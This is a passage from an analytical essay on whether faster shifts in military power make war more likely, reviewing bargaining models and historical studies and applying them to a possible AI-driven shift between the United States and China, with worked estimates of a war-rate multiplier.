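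The calculations so far treat the costs of war as a lasting loss. If war instead does its damage once and the country then recovers, the loss matters less to more patient states. Powell notes that in one of Fearon's models the cost of fighting is close to zero for very patient states. Losing five years' worth of the disputed benefits once is equivalent to a lasting loss of about 0.1 at a 2% discount rate and 0.24 at 5%. With one-off losses of that size, the first example still gives about 17 years at 2%, but at 5% the condition never holds. Impatient leaders are then less likely to start a preventive war, both because they care less about the future and because they feel the immediate costs more.

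### Commitment problems in which speed plays no part

A commitment problem can cause war without a shift in power between states. Powell's 2006 article describes a case in which a state may be able to deter its rival forever by spending heavily on arms every year, but fights because a single war that removes the rival might cost less. President Eisenhower raised this possibility in a 1953 letter to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles about the Soviet Union, writing that if the expense of deterrence went on indefinitely, it would drive the United States either to war or to some form of dictatorship.

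Powell also models a government that fights because winning would help it stay in office. A peaceful settlement would leave more to share at home, but the domestic opposition can't credibly promise to keep sharing it after taking power. The war then comes from a shift in power inside one country, even if the balance between the two states isn't changing.

A forecaster who splits the war rate into commitment problems and everything else should scale up only part of the commitment-problem rate for a faster shift. An AI arms race might well raise the cost of deterrence, but that effect depends on how much the two sides spend and for how long, not on how quickly one overtakes the other.

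### Shifts that states choose

The argument so far assumes that states can't control how the win probability changes. Rising states often have some control, though, and Fearon notes that one may do better by giving up some of its future strength than by provoking an attack. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011) formalizes this idea. In its model, war never happens if states can negotiate over the sources of their power as well as the disputed territory, however large or fast the shift. The rising state gives up enough ships or troops that it can't exploit its rival later, which makes its promise not to do so credible.

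Chadefaux's main example is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The United States had a larger economy than Britain and planned a navy "second to none", and Japan was also expanding its fleet. Under the treaty, the Americans scrapped 15 existing ships and 11 under construction. Chadefaux suspects that such restraint is more common than it looks, because states also hold back without negotiating when they expect others to react. If so, some of the most dangerous shifts are missing from the historical record because states avoided them.

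Bargaining over sources of power fails in some circumstances, and several of them resemble AI. Knowledge and experience are hard to hand over. Some capabilities come in large steps, like a first nuclear weapon, so the rising state must concede too much or too little. The hardest case is when people also want the source of power for its own sake. Chadefaux thinks China might be unwilling to slow its economic growth just to reassure its neighbours, and a government might be equally unwilling to slow AI that cures diseases and runs its industries. States can still bargain over chips and data centres, which are easier to count and limit than know-how.

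In Chadefaux's model, a deal can also fail if the two states are unequally patient. A rising state that cares little about the future won't make sacrifices now, and a declining state that cares a lot about it will fight to avoid decline. Chadefaux tentatively suggests that the most dangerous pairing would be a rising democracy and a declining autocracy, on the guess that autocrats can think further ahead. The United States and China would fit this pairing if American AI gave the United States a growing lead. But Chadefaux warns that nobody can observe discount rates directly, so this justifies some extra concern but not a numerical adjustment.

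The risk of war also depends on whether a rival can see the military investment behind a power shift. In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Monteiro summarises an article he wrote with Alexandre Debs, which argues that economic growth rarely causes large, rapid shifts and that most come from military investments. If a rival could see such an investment clearly, it would attack before the investment made the first state stronger. Knowing this, the first state does not invest, and peace holds. On this account, preventive war requires uncertainty about what the other side is building. Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* contrasts Iran with Japan and Germany in the 1980s, whose economies were catching up with the American one without alarming Washington. Iran's economy was not catching up, but the country could transform its position by deciding to build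 a nuclear weapon.

AI falls between these two types. Companies build it largely for profit, like other sources of growth, but governments can speed it up, slow it down or turn it to military use. A rival can see data centres going up but can't easily judge how capable the models inside them are. Debs and Monteiro's argument implies that this combination of government influence and poor visibility is dangerous, because a state that hopes to hide its progress is not deterred from making it, and a rival unsure of that progress may attack on suspicion.

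## Does the record show that faster shifts led to war more often?

The historical record gives some support to the claim that power shifts lead to war, but much less to the claim that faster shifts lead to war more often. Nobody has the data to estimate m directly, which would require many pairs of states that were similar except in how fast power was shifting between them, a measure of what their leaders expected, and enough wars to compare. Several researchers have tested parts of the question, and they disagree even about whether faster shifts are more or less dangerous.

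### Tests of the preventive motive

The theory is about how fast leaders expect power to shift. *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (Levy, 1987) proposes that the urge to fight now depends on how fast leaders expect their military position to decline, how far behind they expect to fall, how likely they think a later war is, and how they rate their chances of winning. Datasets on military power don't record these expectations.

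In *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, Bell and Johnson (2015) built a statistical model to predict states' future power and used its predictions in place of leaders' expectations. They then tested whether states were more likely to attack rivals expected to grow stronger. They found that the higher a state's expected probability of winning a future war, the more likely the other state in the pair was to start a war against it.

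Bell and Johnson's result is probably the best statistical evidence for the theory, because they measured something close to the win probability in the bargaining models. It supports an m above one, since a faster shift produces a higher expected win probability over any fixed number of years. The effect is tied to changes in win probability, so to get a value for m, a forecaster would also have to know how many percentage points AI would add and by when.

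By contrast, the earlier *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War* (Lemke 2003) defined the motive in measurable terms and found that it was often present when states went to war but had no consistent effect on the probability of war. Both findings can be true if declining states are also common in peacetime.

*Preventive war and sovereign debt* (2022) extends Lemke's data on pairs of major powers from 1816 to 1992 and presents evidence that war was more likely when governments paid higher interest on their debt. The reasoning is that a rising state may have to borrow to compensate its rival, so expensive credit makes a peaceful deal harder to pay for. The paper also has a theoretical result that the most dangerous power shifts are improbable but extreme. If so, a small chance of an enormous AI lead could be worse than near-certainty of a modest one. The paper's historical evidence is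 for the claim about interest rates, not for this result.

The smallest measured effect comes from *Commitment Problems*, a textbook chapter that runs the test on data from 1816 to 2010. It uses only pairs of states with a realistic chance of fighting, meaning neighbours or pairs that included a major power. It scores each pair on how much the ratio of their capabilities changes from one year to the next, from 0 for no change towards 1 for a complete reversal. Military disputes were more likely before larger shifts, and the effect was statistically significant but negligible in practice. Even this small effect may be overstated, because the chapter compares disputes that began in one year with the shift between that year and the next, and a dispute can itself cause a shift by prompting one side to mobilise.

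The scores help check the thresholds in the bargaining models. The average yearly shift was 0.08 and the median 0.05. If a state's chance of winning equals its share of the pair's combined capabilities, a shift of 0.08 between two equal states changes that chance by about 2 percentage points. The 21-point jump in the example of Powell's condition would score 0.57, about seven times the average. Fearon's version, in which the rising state takes all it can, requires a gain of only about one point a year in the same example. That would score 0.04, below the median. If evenly matched states shifted about as much as other pairs, Fearon's version would put them in danger of war in more than half of all years, which plainly didn't happen. The comparison is rough because yearly changes often reverse and leaders may have ignored them, but it still suggests that rising states usually leave their rivals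 more than the bare minimum.

### Tests of speed itself

The most direct test of speed is a master's thesis, Fogg's *Generalizing Power Transitions as a Cause of War* (2009), which found that faster shifts went with a higher probability of war. It covers nearly all pairs of countries between 1821 and 2001, with more than 571,000 observations, each of one pair in one year. Fogg measured power with a standard index that combines population, urban population, electricity, iron and steel output, troop numbers and military spending. The speed of a shift was the average yearly change in the gap in power between two states over the previous five years.

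This result is a poor basis for a multiplier. Fogg counted every use of force as a war, so a border skirmish counts as much as the First World War. The measure of speed also covers the previous five years, when a state that saw a war coming would have been building up its army, so some of the apparent effect of speed on war probably reflects states arming faster because they expected war.

Fogg also explains the result differently from Powell. In Fogg's account, leaders who see their advantage vanishing quickly have less time to think or negotiate, so a small incident can escalate. This mechanism applies to accidents and misjudgements as much as to commitment problems. If Fogg is right, faster shifts would also raise the part of the war rate that the proposed adjustment leaves unchanged.

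Fogg reports that Alsharabati (1997) reached the opposite conclusion, that slower transitions are more dangerous because the two states spend longer near parity and have more time for something to go wrong. The two findings may be compatible, because one can describe the risk per year and the other the risk over a whole transition. For illustration, a slow transition might carry a 2% annual risk for thirty years and a fast one a 3% annual risk for ten. The fast one is more dangerous in any given year, but its total risk is 26%, compared with 45% for the slow one. A forecast for the next ten years depends mostly on the annual risk, so m should be an annual multiplier.

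Kim and Morrow's 1992 article, *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, gives a theoretical reason to expect mixed results. In their model, war happens only if both sides are willing to fight. A rising state is more willing if it tolerates risk, dislikes the existing arrangement, expects low costs and is growing slowly. A state that is growing quickly does better by waiting. Speed therefore makes the rising state more inclined to back down, but it also makes the declining state more willing to fight, and the theory alone doesn't settle which effect is larger. Backing down can avert a war over a particular demand, but it can't remove the declining state's fear of what comes later.

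Kim and Morrow also separate the speed of a shift from parity, arguing that a foreseeable shift should have the same effect whether it takes the rising state to 70%, 100% or 130% of its rival's strength. If so, overtaking the rival has no special importance, and a widening American lead in AI could be as dangerous as China catching up.

They doubt that power shifts cause big wars directly, since no state starts a war it expects to be long and bloody. In their account, shifts cause small wars, which other powers then join, as they did after Austria attacked Serbia in 1914 and Germany attacked Poland in 1939. A speed multiplier would then apply to the rate of small wars, such as one over Taiwan, and a forecaster of big wars would need a separate estimate of the chance that a small war spreads. Their statistical work found that measures of a state's strength have to include support from its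 allies. A declining state can gain allies faster than it can grow, which slows the shift it faces.

### Great powers that fell quickly

The strongest evidence against assuming that m exceeds one comes from *Graceful Decline?* (MacDonald and Parent, 2011). MacDonald and Parent studied whether declining great powers fight or retrench (cut their commitments to match their reduced means). They examined eighteen cases since 1870 in which a great power dropped at least one place in the ranking of economic output and stayed there for five years or more.

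According to International Security's *Resurrecting Retrenchment*, MacDonald and Parent's summary for policymakers, declining powers retrenched in eleven to fifteen of the eighteen cases. Their military spending grew by 2.2% over five years, compared with 8.4% for other great powers. They were 26% less likely than the average great power to start an interstate dispute, and much less likely to escalate one. In one to four of the cases, war broke out around the time the declining power was overtaken.

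MacDonald and Parent found that the rate of decline was the best predictor of how a state responded. The faster a state declined, the more drastically it retrenched and the more likely it was to drop risky commitments, lean on other states and avoid starting or escalating disputes. States in steep decline signed an average of 3.6 new alliance agreements in five years, about twice the usual number. Read literally, these findings imply an m below one.

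The sample makes that reading less secure. The study included only states that lost their place for at least five years, so it would miss a declining state that fought early, won and kept its place, which would be the clearest example of preventive war. The cases also overlap heavily. Defense One (2018) notes that in a later set of sixteen cases, Britain was the declining power six times and Germany the rising power eight times. Britain may have been unusually good at managing decline. With so few cases, even the highest count, four wars in eighteen, gives a 95% interval for the war rate of 6% to 48%.

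The finding is still consistent with bargaining theory. Below the threshold for war, a declining state should make peaceful concessions, such as retrenchment, and should concede more the faster it is losing strength. If shifts in economic ranking never reached the threshold, faster decline could have been more peaceful in the past and could still be more violent once AI pushes shifts past the threshold.

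The prospect of recovery may matter as well. Six of the fifteen retrenching states later regained their old rank, so waiting was reasonable. A government that believed a rival's AI lead would compound might not expect to recover.

### Experiments on willingness to fight

In experiments, researchers tell people what to expect, so they don't have to guess what people expected. In laboratory bargaining games, such as those in Quek's 2016 experiments, subjects play abstract roles such as "player A". Tingley's *Rising Power on the Mind* summarises earlier findings from such games, which show that people more often reject a proposed division of a resource when the proposer's bargaining power is about to grow, even though rejection leaves both players worse off. The effect disappears when the growth is small.

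Tingley then tested the idea with a more realistic scenario. In the winter of 2013–14, 1,372 Americans recruited online read about a fictional island that the United States shared with another country, which proposed to take over a small part of the American territory. Half of the descriptions said the other country would become slightly more powerful in future, and half said much more powerful. Some also said that both governments would publicly commit to the new division. Respondents then either accepted the proposal or rejected it, which meant conflict.

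Without a public commitment, respondents were significantly more likely to reject the proposal when the rival would become much more powerful. With a commitment, the size of the shift made no detectable difference. This fits poorly with a theory in which such promises are worthless. Tingley attributes it to many people valuing consistency and expecting others to keep their word. The share of respondents who chose the aggressive answer was between roughly 30% and 70% in every version, so the larger shift can't have raised that share by a factor of much more than 2.3.

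When asked to explain their answers, the largest group of respondents wrote about using American strength while it lasted. Others wrote about the costs of war or suggested alternatives, such as selling the island.

In a second experiment, with 1,388 other respondents, the United States was the rising power. Most respondents did not want to take more territory, and support for taking it was lower than support for resisting had been in the first experiment. To get any support, Tingley had to tell respondents that many Americans disliked the existing division. Citizens of a rising power may be less greedy than the models assume, but this helps keep the peace only if the declining state believes it.

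These experiments varied the size of the shift but not how long it took, so they don't isolate the effect of speed. The participants were also ordinary Americans answering a short paid survey, whereas leaders have intelligence reports, advisers and months to deliberate, and are responsible for any deaths that result. Tingley defends the method by arguing that leaders are people too and that they listen to public opinion. That is a reasonable basis for expecting an effect in the same direction among leaders, but not one of the same size.

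### Few fast shifts, hidden expectations and speeds outside the data

The data contain very few fast shifts between great powers, partly because economic growth rarely produces them. In the best-known test of power transition theory, by Organski and Kugler, five of ten overtakings ended in war. Suppose four of the five fastest had ended in war, compared with one of the five slowest. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in five. A true fourfold effect could therefore go undetected in a sample this small.

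Expectations are hard to establish even for recent wars. *Putin's Preventive War* looks at Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine as a preventive war, and quotes Jens Stoltenberg, then NATO's secretary general, saying that Putin "went to war to prevent NATO, more NATO, close to his borders". It acknowledges that historians will keep debating whether strategy or nationalist ideology explains the war better. If the motive for a war that began in 2022 is disputed, any coding of motives for nineteenth-century wars involves a good deal of guesswork.

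The speed of an AI-driven shift could also fall outside anything in the data. In the earlier example, a win probability climbs from 0.4 to 0.8. If that took ten years, the shift would score about 0.16 a year on the scale in *Commitment Problems*, twice the average, and it would have to continue in the same direction every year. The score would be 0.30 a year over five years and 0.45 over three. The large yearly shifts in the data probably come mostly from mobilisation, defeat or collapse, none of which resembles one great power pulling steadily ahead of another in peacetime.

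The index would also miss a lead in AI until it had produced more steel, electricity, troops or spending, and a rival would react much sooner. Levy suggests that limited shifts are most likely to provoke a preventive war when they carry the rising state over a military threshold, such as acquiring nuclear weapons. Acquiring AI that could find hidden submarines would cross such a threshold, but it might barely change a measure of national capabilities.

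### The range of multipliers

The studies measure how shifting power affects all wars or disputes, whereas m applies only to those that commitment problems cause, so it is easier to set a range for the overall effect first. MacDonald and Parent's figure for starting disputes gives a low end of about 0.75. A doubling of the overall war rate would probably have been visible to Lemke and in *Commitment Problems*, where the effects were inconsistent or negligible, so a factor of 2 seems a reasonable high end for shifts at ordinary historical speeds, though this is a judgement.

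If half of past wars came from commitment problems, an overall range of 0.75 to 2 corresponds to an m between 0.5 and 3. A central value slightly above one, perhaps 1.2 to 1.5, gives Bell and Johnson's result some weight without ignoring the null results. If commitment problems caused only a tenth of wars, the same overall range corresponds to an m between 0 and 11. A forecaster who doesn't want to use such a wide range can instead apply the 0.75 to 2 range to the whole war rate.

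These limits apply only to shifts about as fast as those of the past two centuries. If AI produced a shift large and fast enough to meet Powell's condition, the data would put no upper limit on m. They would also give little reason to expect an m below one, because the peaceful declines that MacDonald and Parent studied were much slower.

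## How fast could AI shift power between the United States and China?

Researchers have measured how fast AI systems improve, how far Chinese models trail American ones, and how much computing power each country has, but nobody has measured how fast AI is changing who would win a war between the United States and China. To estimate a win probability from these figures, a forecaster has to assume that one country gains more from AI than the other, that its economy and armed forces put the advantage to use, and that this changes the outcome of a war. There is less evidence for each assumption than for the one before it.

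### How fast AI systems are improving

The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR gives models tasks that skilled people have also attempted, then estimates each model's time horizon. A time horizon of one hour means that the model completes half of the tasks that take people an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that time horizons on largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase each year. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours.

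The doubling time of AI time horizons is more robust than the horizon estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

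We can infer little from either number about tasks without a clear right answer. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and that METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Planning a military campaign is closer to that kind of task than to fixing software, because commanders rarely learn whether a plan is good until they use it.

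AI is also speeding up its own development. METR examined this at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that progress was about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the acceleration was probably due to AI doing research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings.

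### How large the American lead is

AI could progress quickly without shifting power quickly. If both countries' systems improved tenfold a year and neither gained on the other, each country's probability of winning a war might not change at all.

Estimates of the gap between the leading American and Chinese models are fairly similar. Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, put the American lead at about six months, as reported in The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). Dan Wang puts it at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, and Ahmed (2026) warns of a gap of up to nine months in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports a performance gap of around 3%, the smallest on record.

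The performance gap between American and Chinese AI models can widen even if the lag in months stays constant or shrinks. At METR's doubling time for task length, a lag of six to nine months means that the best American model handles tasks three to six times as long as the best Chinese one. If the doubling time halved, the same lag would mean tasks 10 to 32 times as long. That would be a larger advantage, provided that the ability to handle longer tasks is what matters.

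Models are also easier to steal than data centres. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage writes that leading companies are far from ready to stop sophisticated state attackers from stealing their technology. He therefore expects other states to stay close behind the United States, limited mainly by the computing power they have for adapting and running AI.

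The American lead in computing power is much larger. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate that Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI sites in China, has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips (90% interval: 36,000 to 141,000). SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI site, has about 14 times as much, and Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to stay far behind it until at least 2028.

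Comparing the largest sites exaggerates the national gap. Wang gives the United States roughly seven times China's total computing power, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, gives nine times. The gap is unlikely to close soon, because Huawei makes roughly 25 times less total computing power than Nvidia. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to improve substantially by 2030 but think it unlikely to catch up while export controls last. (Nvidia sells to many countries, so the factor of 25 is not a ratio between the United States and China.)

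None of these figures measures military power, and each leaves out something different.

| Measure | Latest figure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon, from Kinniment and colleagues | Doubles every 3.6 months | Work that is hard to score, and any comparison with China |
| Lead in models, from Freedom Frequency | Six to nine months | Whether armed forces use the models |
| Largest sites, from Cottier and Bye | Horinger has 7% of Colossus 2's capacity | Computing power spread over other sites, and what either site is for |
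| National computing power, from Parrack | Nine to one | Ships, missiles, factories, geography and nuclear weapons |

### From computing power to the outcome of a war

Parrack gives the clearest account of how computing power could turn into national power. A country with more computing power can run more AI researchers and experiments at once, which speeds up its AI progress. It can also run more AI workers across its economy and, if needed, its military. Parrack expects computing power to provide more speed and labour as AI improves, so a nine-to-one advantage would matter more each year even if the ratio stayed the same.

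A rough calculation gives a sense of the possible size of the shift. Suppose the two countries would otherwise be evenly matched, each side's win probability equals its share of their combined military strength, and a fraction w of that strength comes to depend on computing power. With nine-tenths of the computing power, the American win probability is

0.5 × (1 − w) + 0.9 × w = 0.5 + 0.4w.

If a tenth of military strength depended on computing power, the United States would gain 4 percentage points. If half did, the gain would be 20 points, roughly the minimum needed to meet Powell's condition when each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. These numbers are only an illustration, and nobody knows what share of military strength depends on computing power today or how fast that share is growing.

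The calculation also assumes that a country can pool all its computing power, and Parrack considers the objection that it might not. If five American companies held equal shares of American computing power and did not cooperate, while China pooled all of its own, each American company would have less than twice China's total.

Putting AI to military use also takes time. James Fearon, whose bargaining model appeared earlier, writes in the same RAND collection that even a brilliant design for drone swarms needs factories, production processes and thousands of small decisions, then thousands more decisions before an army can fight with it. These decisions involve organisations with conflicting interests, and more intelligence doesn't remove those conflicts. Fearon suggests that the most important military effect may come from using AI to make the defence industry far more efficient, which he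 thinks depends more on how well a society and its government work than on AI. The country with the best models may not gain the most. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, notes that Chinese leaders might be content to let the Americans develop advanced AI first, expecting China to be better at using it.

### Which state is rising?

Economic growth has made China the rising state in most accounts, but a widening American lead in AI could make it the declining one.

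*An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory*, a preprint posted in August 2026, criticises a tendency among scholars to treat AI as a separate capability, when it could change the sources of power that power transition theory starts from. One of these is population, and China has about four times as many people as the United States. If AI workers could do most of what people do, computing power would start to count as population, and the United States has seven or nine times as much of it as China.

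The effects of economic growth and AI may partly cancel. Suppose growth moves the win probability one percentage point a year towards China, as in the earlier example of economies growing at 6% and 2%, while AI moves it one point a year towards the United States. The net shift is zero, and neither state has a reason to fight now rather than later. A forecaster who counts only the effect of AI would overestimate the risk of war. If AI instead moved the probability by five points a year, China's win probability would fall by four points a year.

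An American lead might also be temporary. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes how China's vast expansion of electricity supply could help it narrow the gap. Today China lacks chips more than electricity, but this could change if Huawei's chips improve or export controls fail. A Chinese government that expected to catch up in the 2030s would have good reason to wait, much like the declining powers that retrenched and later regained their rank. The United States would then expect to lose ground, and might be tempted to start a preventive war to keep its lead. Mueller mentions this possibility, citing a 2025 RAND paper on preventive attack by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash.

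Judging by Chinese policy, Beijing probably now expects a smaller shift in power than American AI companies describe. Rendall and colleagues find that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, which would be odd if its government foresaw a permanent and overwhelming American advantage. Chinese leaders may doubt that such an advantage is possible, or expect to copy the technology behind it.

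### Would nuclear weapons cancel the shift?

Fearon raises the most serious objection to a large change in p. Before nuclear weapons, a state's ability to resist invasion depended on the size of its armed forces, which depended on its population and economy. Nuclear weapons broke this link because they allow a state to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and 2% of China's, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion by anyone.

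AI could restore the old link only if it let a state destroy almost all of a rival's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack or stop almost all of them in flight. Fearon thinks both are unlikely. A surprise attack would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stocks at about the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the attack in real conditions, so even a superintelligent system could not give its government a reliable estimate of the odds. The defender can make the attack harder by using decoys and choosing routes and positions at random. A state facing missile defences can deliver nuclear bombs by other means, such as undersea drones or smuggling. Russia has already developed a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently partly out of concern about American missile defences.

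If Fearon is right, war between nuclear states is mainly a contest over which side will accept a higher risk of nuclear war, so the outcome depends at least as much on which side cares more as on which is stronger. A state could double its economy with AI and barely change what it could gain by fighting, so the shift in p would be close to zero for any war over a nuclear state's survival. The costs of war would also stay enormous.

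Nuclear deterrence protects Taiwan much less than it protects Beijing or Washington. Fearon accepts that the first states to exploit AI on the battlefield may be able to seize territory that is less than vital to a nuclear opponent. Better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific early in an attack on Taiwan. Fearon guesses that AI will favour defenders overall once more than one state has it, because attackers have to cross open ground. Fear of hidden cyber intrusions might also make either side hesitate before a complex operation. But a side that could find every intrusion in its own systems while disabling the other's communications would have a large advantage, at least for a while.

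Fearon's argument relies heavily on countermeasures, which take time. Over ten years, China could disperse its launchers, cut its command systems off from outside networks and build more submarines, but it could hardly do so in two. Fearon grants that a shorter path to advanced AI could plausibly be more destabilising because governments might panic. So the case for a negligible change in p is strong for slow shifts and weaker for very fast ones.

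### What leaders expect

Mueller argues that deterrence depends less on the actual pace of AI progress than on what decision-makers expect, and compares a China facing decisive defeat in the AI race to Japan in 1941, which started a disastrous war out of strategic desperation. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) trace the danger of an all-out race to the expectation that the first state to develop advanced AI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They recommend that, however fast AI progresses, the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against AI-enabled weapons.

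A rival's doubts could also make the shift it expects smaller than the technology would justify. According to *Demonstrating Restraint*, a rival government may doubt that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, that the United States is on track to get one, or that it would use one to threaten the rival's survival. A government that saw a one-in-four chance of a 40-point shift would expect a shift of 10 points on average. This average may understate the danger, given the earlier theoretical finding that improbable but extreme shifts are the most dangerous. The same paper cites evidence that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's success at Go as a sign of American state power. Beijing may therefore react to progress at private companies that Washington doesn't control.

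Even a frightened government would attack only if it believed that attacking would help. Mueller thinks a few small strikes would not be enough to cripple the large and varied American AI industry, and larger strikes would risk nuclear retaliation. Sabotage, cyberattacks and assassinations are cheaper and easier to deny, but they would probably achieve less. Much preventive action might therefore cause fewer than the thousand battle deaths that many datasets require for a war. Mueller also expects AI to take more than a few years to spread through economies and armed forces after it reaches human level, which leaves a rival time to respond in other ways.

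*Demonstrating Restraint* notes that estimates of the likelihood of preventive conflict vary dramatically. Burdette and colleagues are at the low end. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who want states to deter one another from seeking AI dominance, are at the high end. Burdette, Mueller and two co-authors titled a 2025 article "Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't".

### Could a faster shift be safer?

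Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues that a faster transition to advanced AI could reduce the danger. In her view, the risk comes from the long period before advanced AI arrives, when governments can't tell what their rivals have or how they would react. The United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises between 1945 and 1962 under similar uncertainty. A faster transition would shorten the uncertain period, and advanced AI might then help governments foresee how a rival would interpret their actions.

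Kreps's argument assumes that governments can observe one another's progress reasonably well, for example from published test results or the size of computing sites. The heavy redactions in METR's assessment suggest that this assumption may fail when progress is fastest. Anthropic said it removed information that could accelerate other AI developers, and companies will have more such information to protect as AI does more of the research. Unlike Kreps, Brundage expects the pace itself to cause international crises, because competitors cut corners on safety and security.

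Both arguments concern misjudgement and accidents, so they apply to the part of the war rate that m does not change. The same is true of a warning from Rendall and colleagues that weaker nuclear states might hand launch decisions to machines as they fall behind. Kreps's argument could justify lowering that part of the rate if the transition is fast and visible, but would justify raising it if the transition is fast and secret.

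### Three scenarios

The three scenarios below are assumptions chosen to cover the range of views above, and no study has estimated them. Each describes how leaders in both countries expect the chance of winning a conventional war over something like Taiwan to shift. The United States is the rising state in all three, so p is the American win probability, which starts at 0.5. The calculation with w roughly checks the size of each shift. The number of years a shift takes depends mostly on how quickly armed forces can adopt AI.

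In the slow scenario, AI spreads like earlier general-purpose technologies. Chinese models stay a few months behind American ones, the speed of change depends on factories and military procurement, and countermeasures keep up. Computing power eventually determines at most a quarter of military strength.

The fast scenario assumes that AI speeds up research and weapons production while the American lead in computing power lasts into the 2030s. It also assumes that between a quarter and three-quarters of military strength comes to depend on AI.

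In the very fast scenario, AI research accelerates roughly as Cotra's extrapolation implies, and leaders come to believe that half or more of military strength will soon depend on computing power. Armies cannot re-equip in a year, so much of this shift might exist only in leaders' expectations, but a government deciding whether to attack would act on those expectations.

| Scenario (assumed) | Change in p | Years | Percentage points a year |
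|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0 to 10 points | 15 to 25 | 0 to 0.7 |
| Fast | 10 to 30 points | 5 to 10 | 1 to 6 |
| Very fast | 20 to 40 points | 1 to 3 | 7 to 40 |

In the slow scenario, ordinary Chinese growth could cancel or reverse the shift, so a forecaster who expects slow progress should not assume that China is the declining state. A forecaster who expects the American lead to be temporary should add a later period in which p falls again and the United States, rather than China, has a reason to fight early.

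## How can the speed of a shift be turned into a change in the war rate?

A forecaster who has chosen a speed in percentage points a year, such as one from the three scenarios, still needs a rule for turning it into a chance of war. The forecaster can use the bargaining condition to estimate how much more often war would be worth fighting when the shift is fast, which gives the speed multiplier m. This works better than multiplying the whole war rate by however much faster the new shift is, a rule that soon fails. The multiplier should apply only to wars that commitment problems cause, and only to the extent that a fast shift is likely and leaders expect it. Nobody has measured the inputs, so all the worked figures are illustrations.

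The examples start from an annual war rate, h, of 0.8%. This is close to the 80,000 Hours estimate of 0.77%, which covers several great powers, not just the United States and China. At 0.8% a year, the chance of war over ten years is 7.7%.

### Multiplying the rate by the speed

If v is the speed of a shift in percentage points a year, the simplest rule is

new h = old h × (new v ÷ old v).

A win probability that rises from 0.4 to 0.8 gains 1.3 percentage points a year if the rise takes thirty years and 8 points a year if it takes five. The second shift is six times as fast, so the annual war rate, h, is multiplied by 6. It goes from 0.8% to 4.8%, and the ten-year chance of war goes from 7.7% to 39%.

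The same rise in a single year, the extreme of the very fast scenario, is thirty times as fast as the thirty-year version. The rule then gives a war rate of 24% a year and a 94% chance of war within ten years. Starting from the 3.4% a year that Organski and Kugler's count implies, it gives 102% a year, which can't be a probability. The rule also gives a rate of zero when the balance of power isn't changing, even though states fight for other reasons too.

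One repair is to use the higher rate only while the shift lasts. But a shift six times as fast ends in a sixth of the time. A rate of 0.8% a year for thirty years gives a 21% chance of war, and 4.8% a year for five years gives 22%. The repaired rule therefore assigns every shift about the same total risk, regardless of its length. That is a defensible reading of history, but it omits the idea that faster shifts are more dangerous.

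The rule also ignores the size of the shift. A gain of 2 points in one month is 24 points a year, 18 times as fast as the thirty-year rise. In the bargaining model, a declining state would fight over 2 points only if the two sides together expected to lose less than that by fighting. If Powell is right that economic growth shifts power too little to cause wars of this kind, doubling the speed of such a shift may still cause none.

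### How often would war pay?

Under the bargaining condition, war is unavoidable when the costs of fighting fall below a threshold that depends on the size and speed of the shift. A faster shift raises this threshold. *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (2021) adds trade barriers to the standard model, and there too a declining state refrains from preventive war only if fighting would cost it enough.

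Suppose each side would lose the same amount c by fighting. The condition for a shift that takes T years is then δ^T(p_T − c) > p_0 + c, and solving it for c gives the limit

c* = (δ^T × p_T − p_0) ÷ (1 + δ^T).

For a rise from 0.4 to 0.8 over five years at a 2% discount rate, δ^T is 0.906, so c* is (0.725 − 0.4) ÷ 1.906 = 0.170. If the same rise takes thirty years, δ^T is 0.552, so c* is (0.442 − 0.4) ÷ 1.552 = 0.027.

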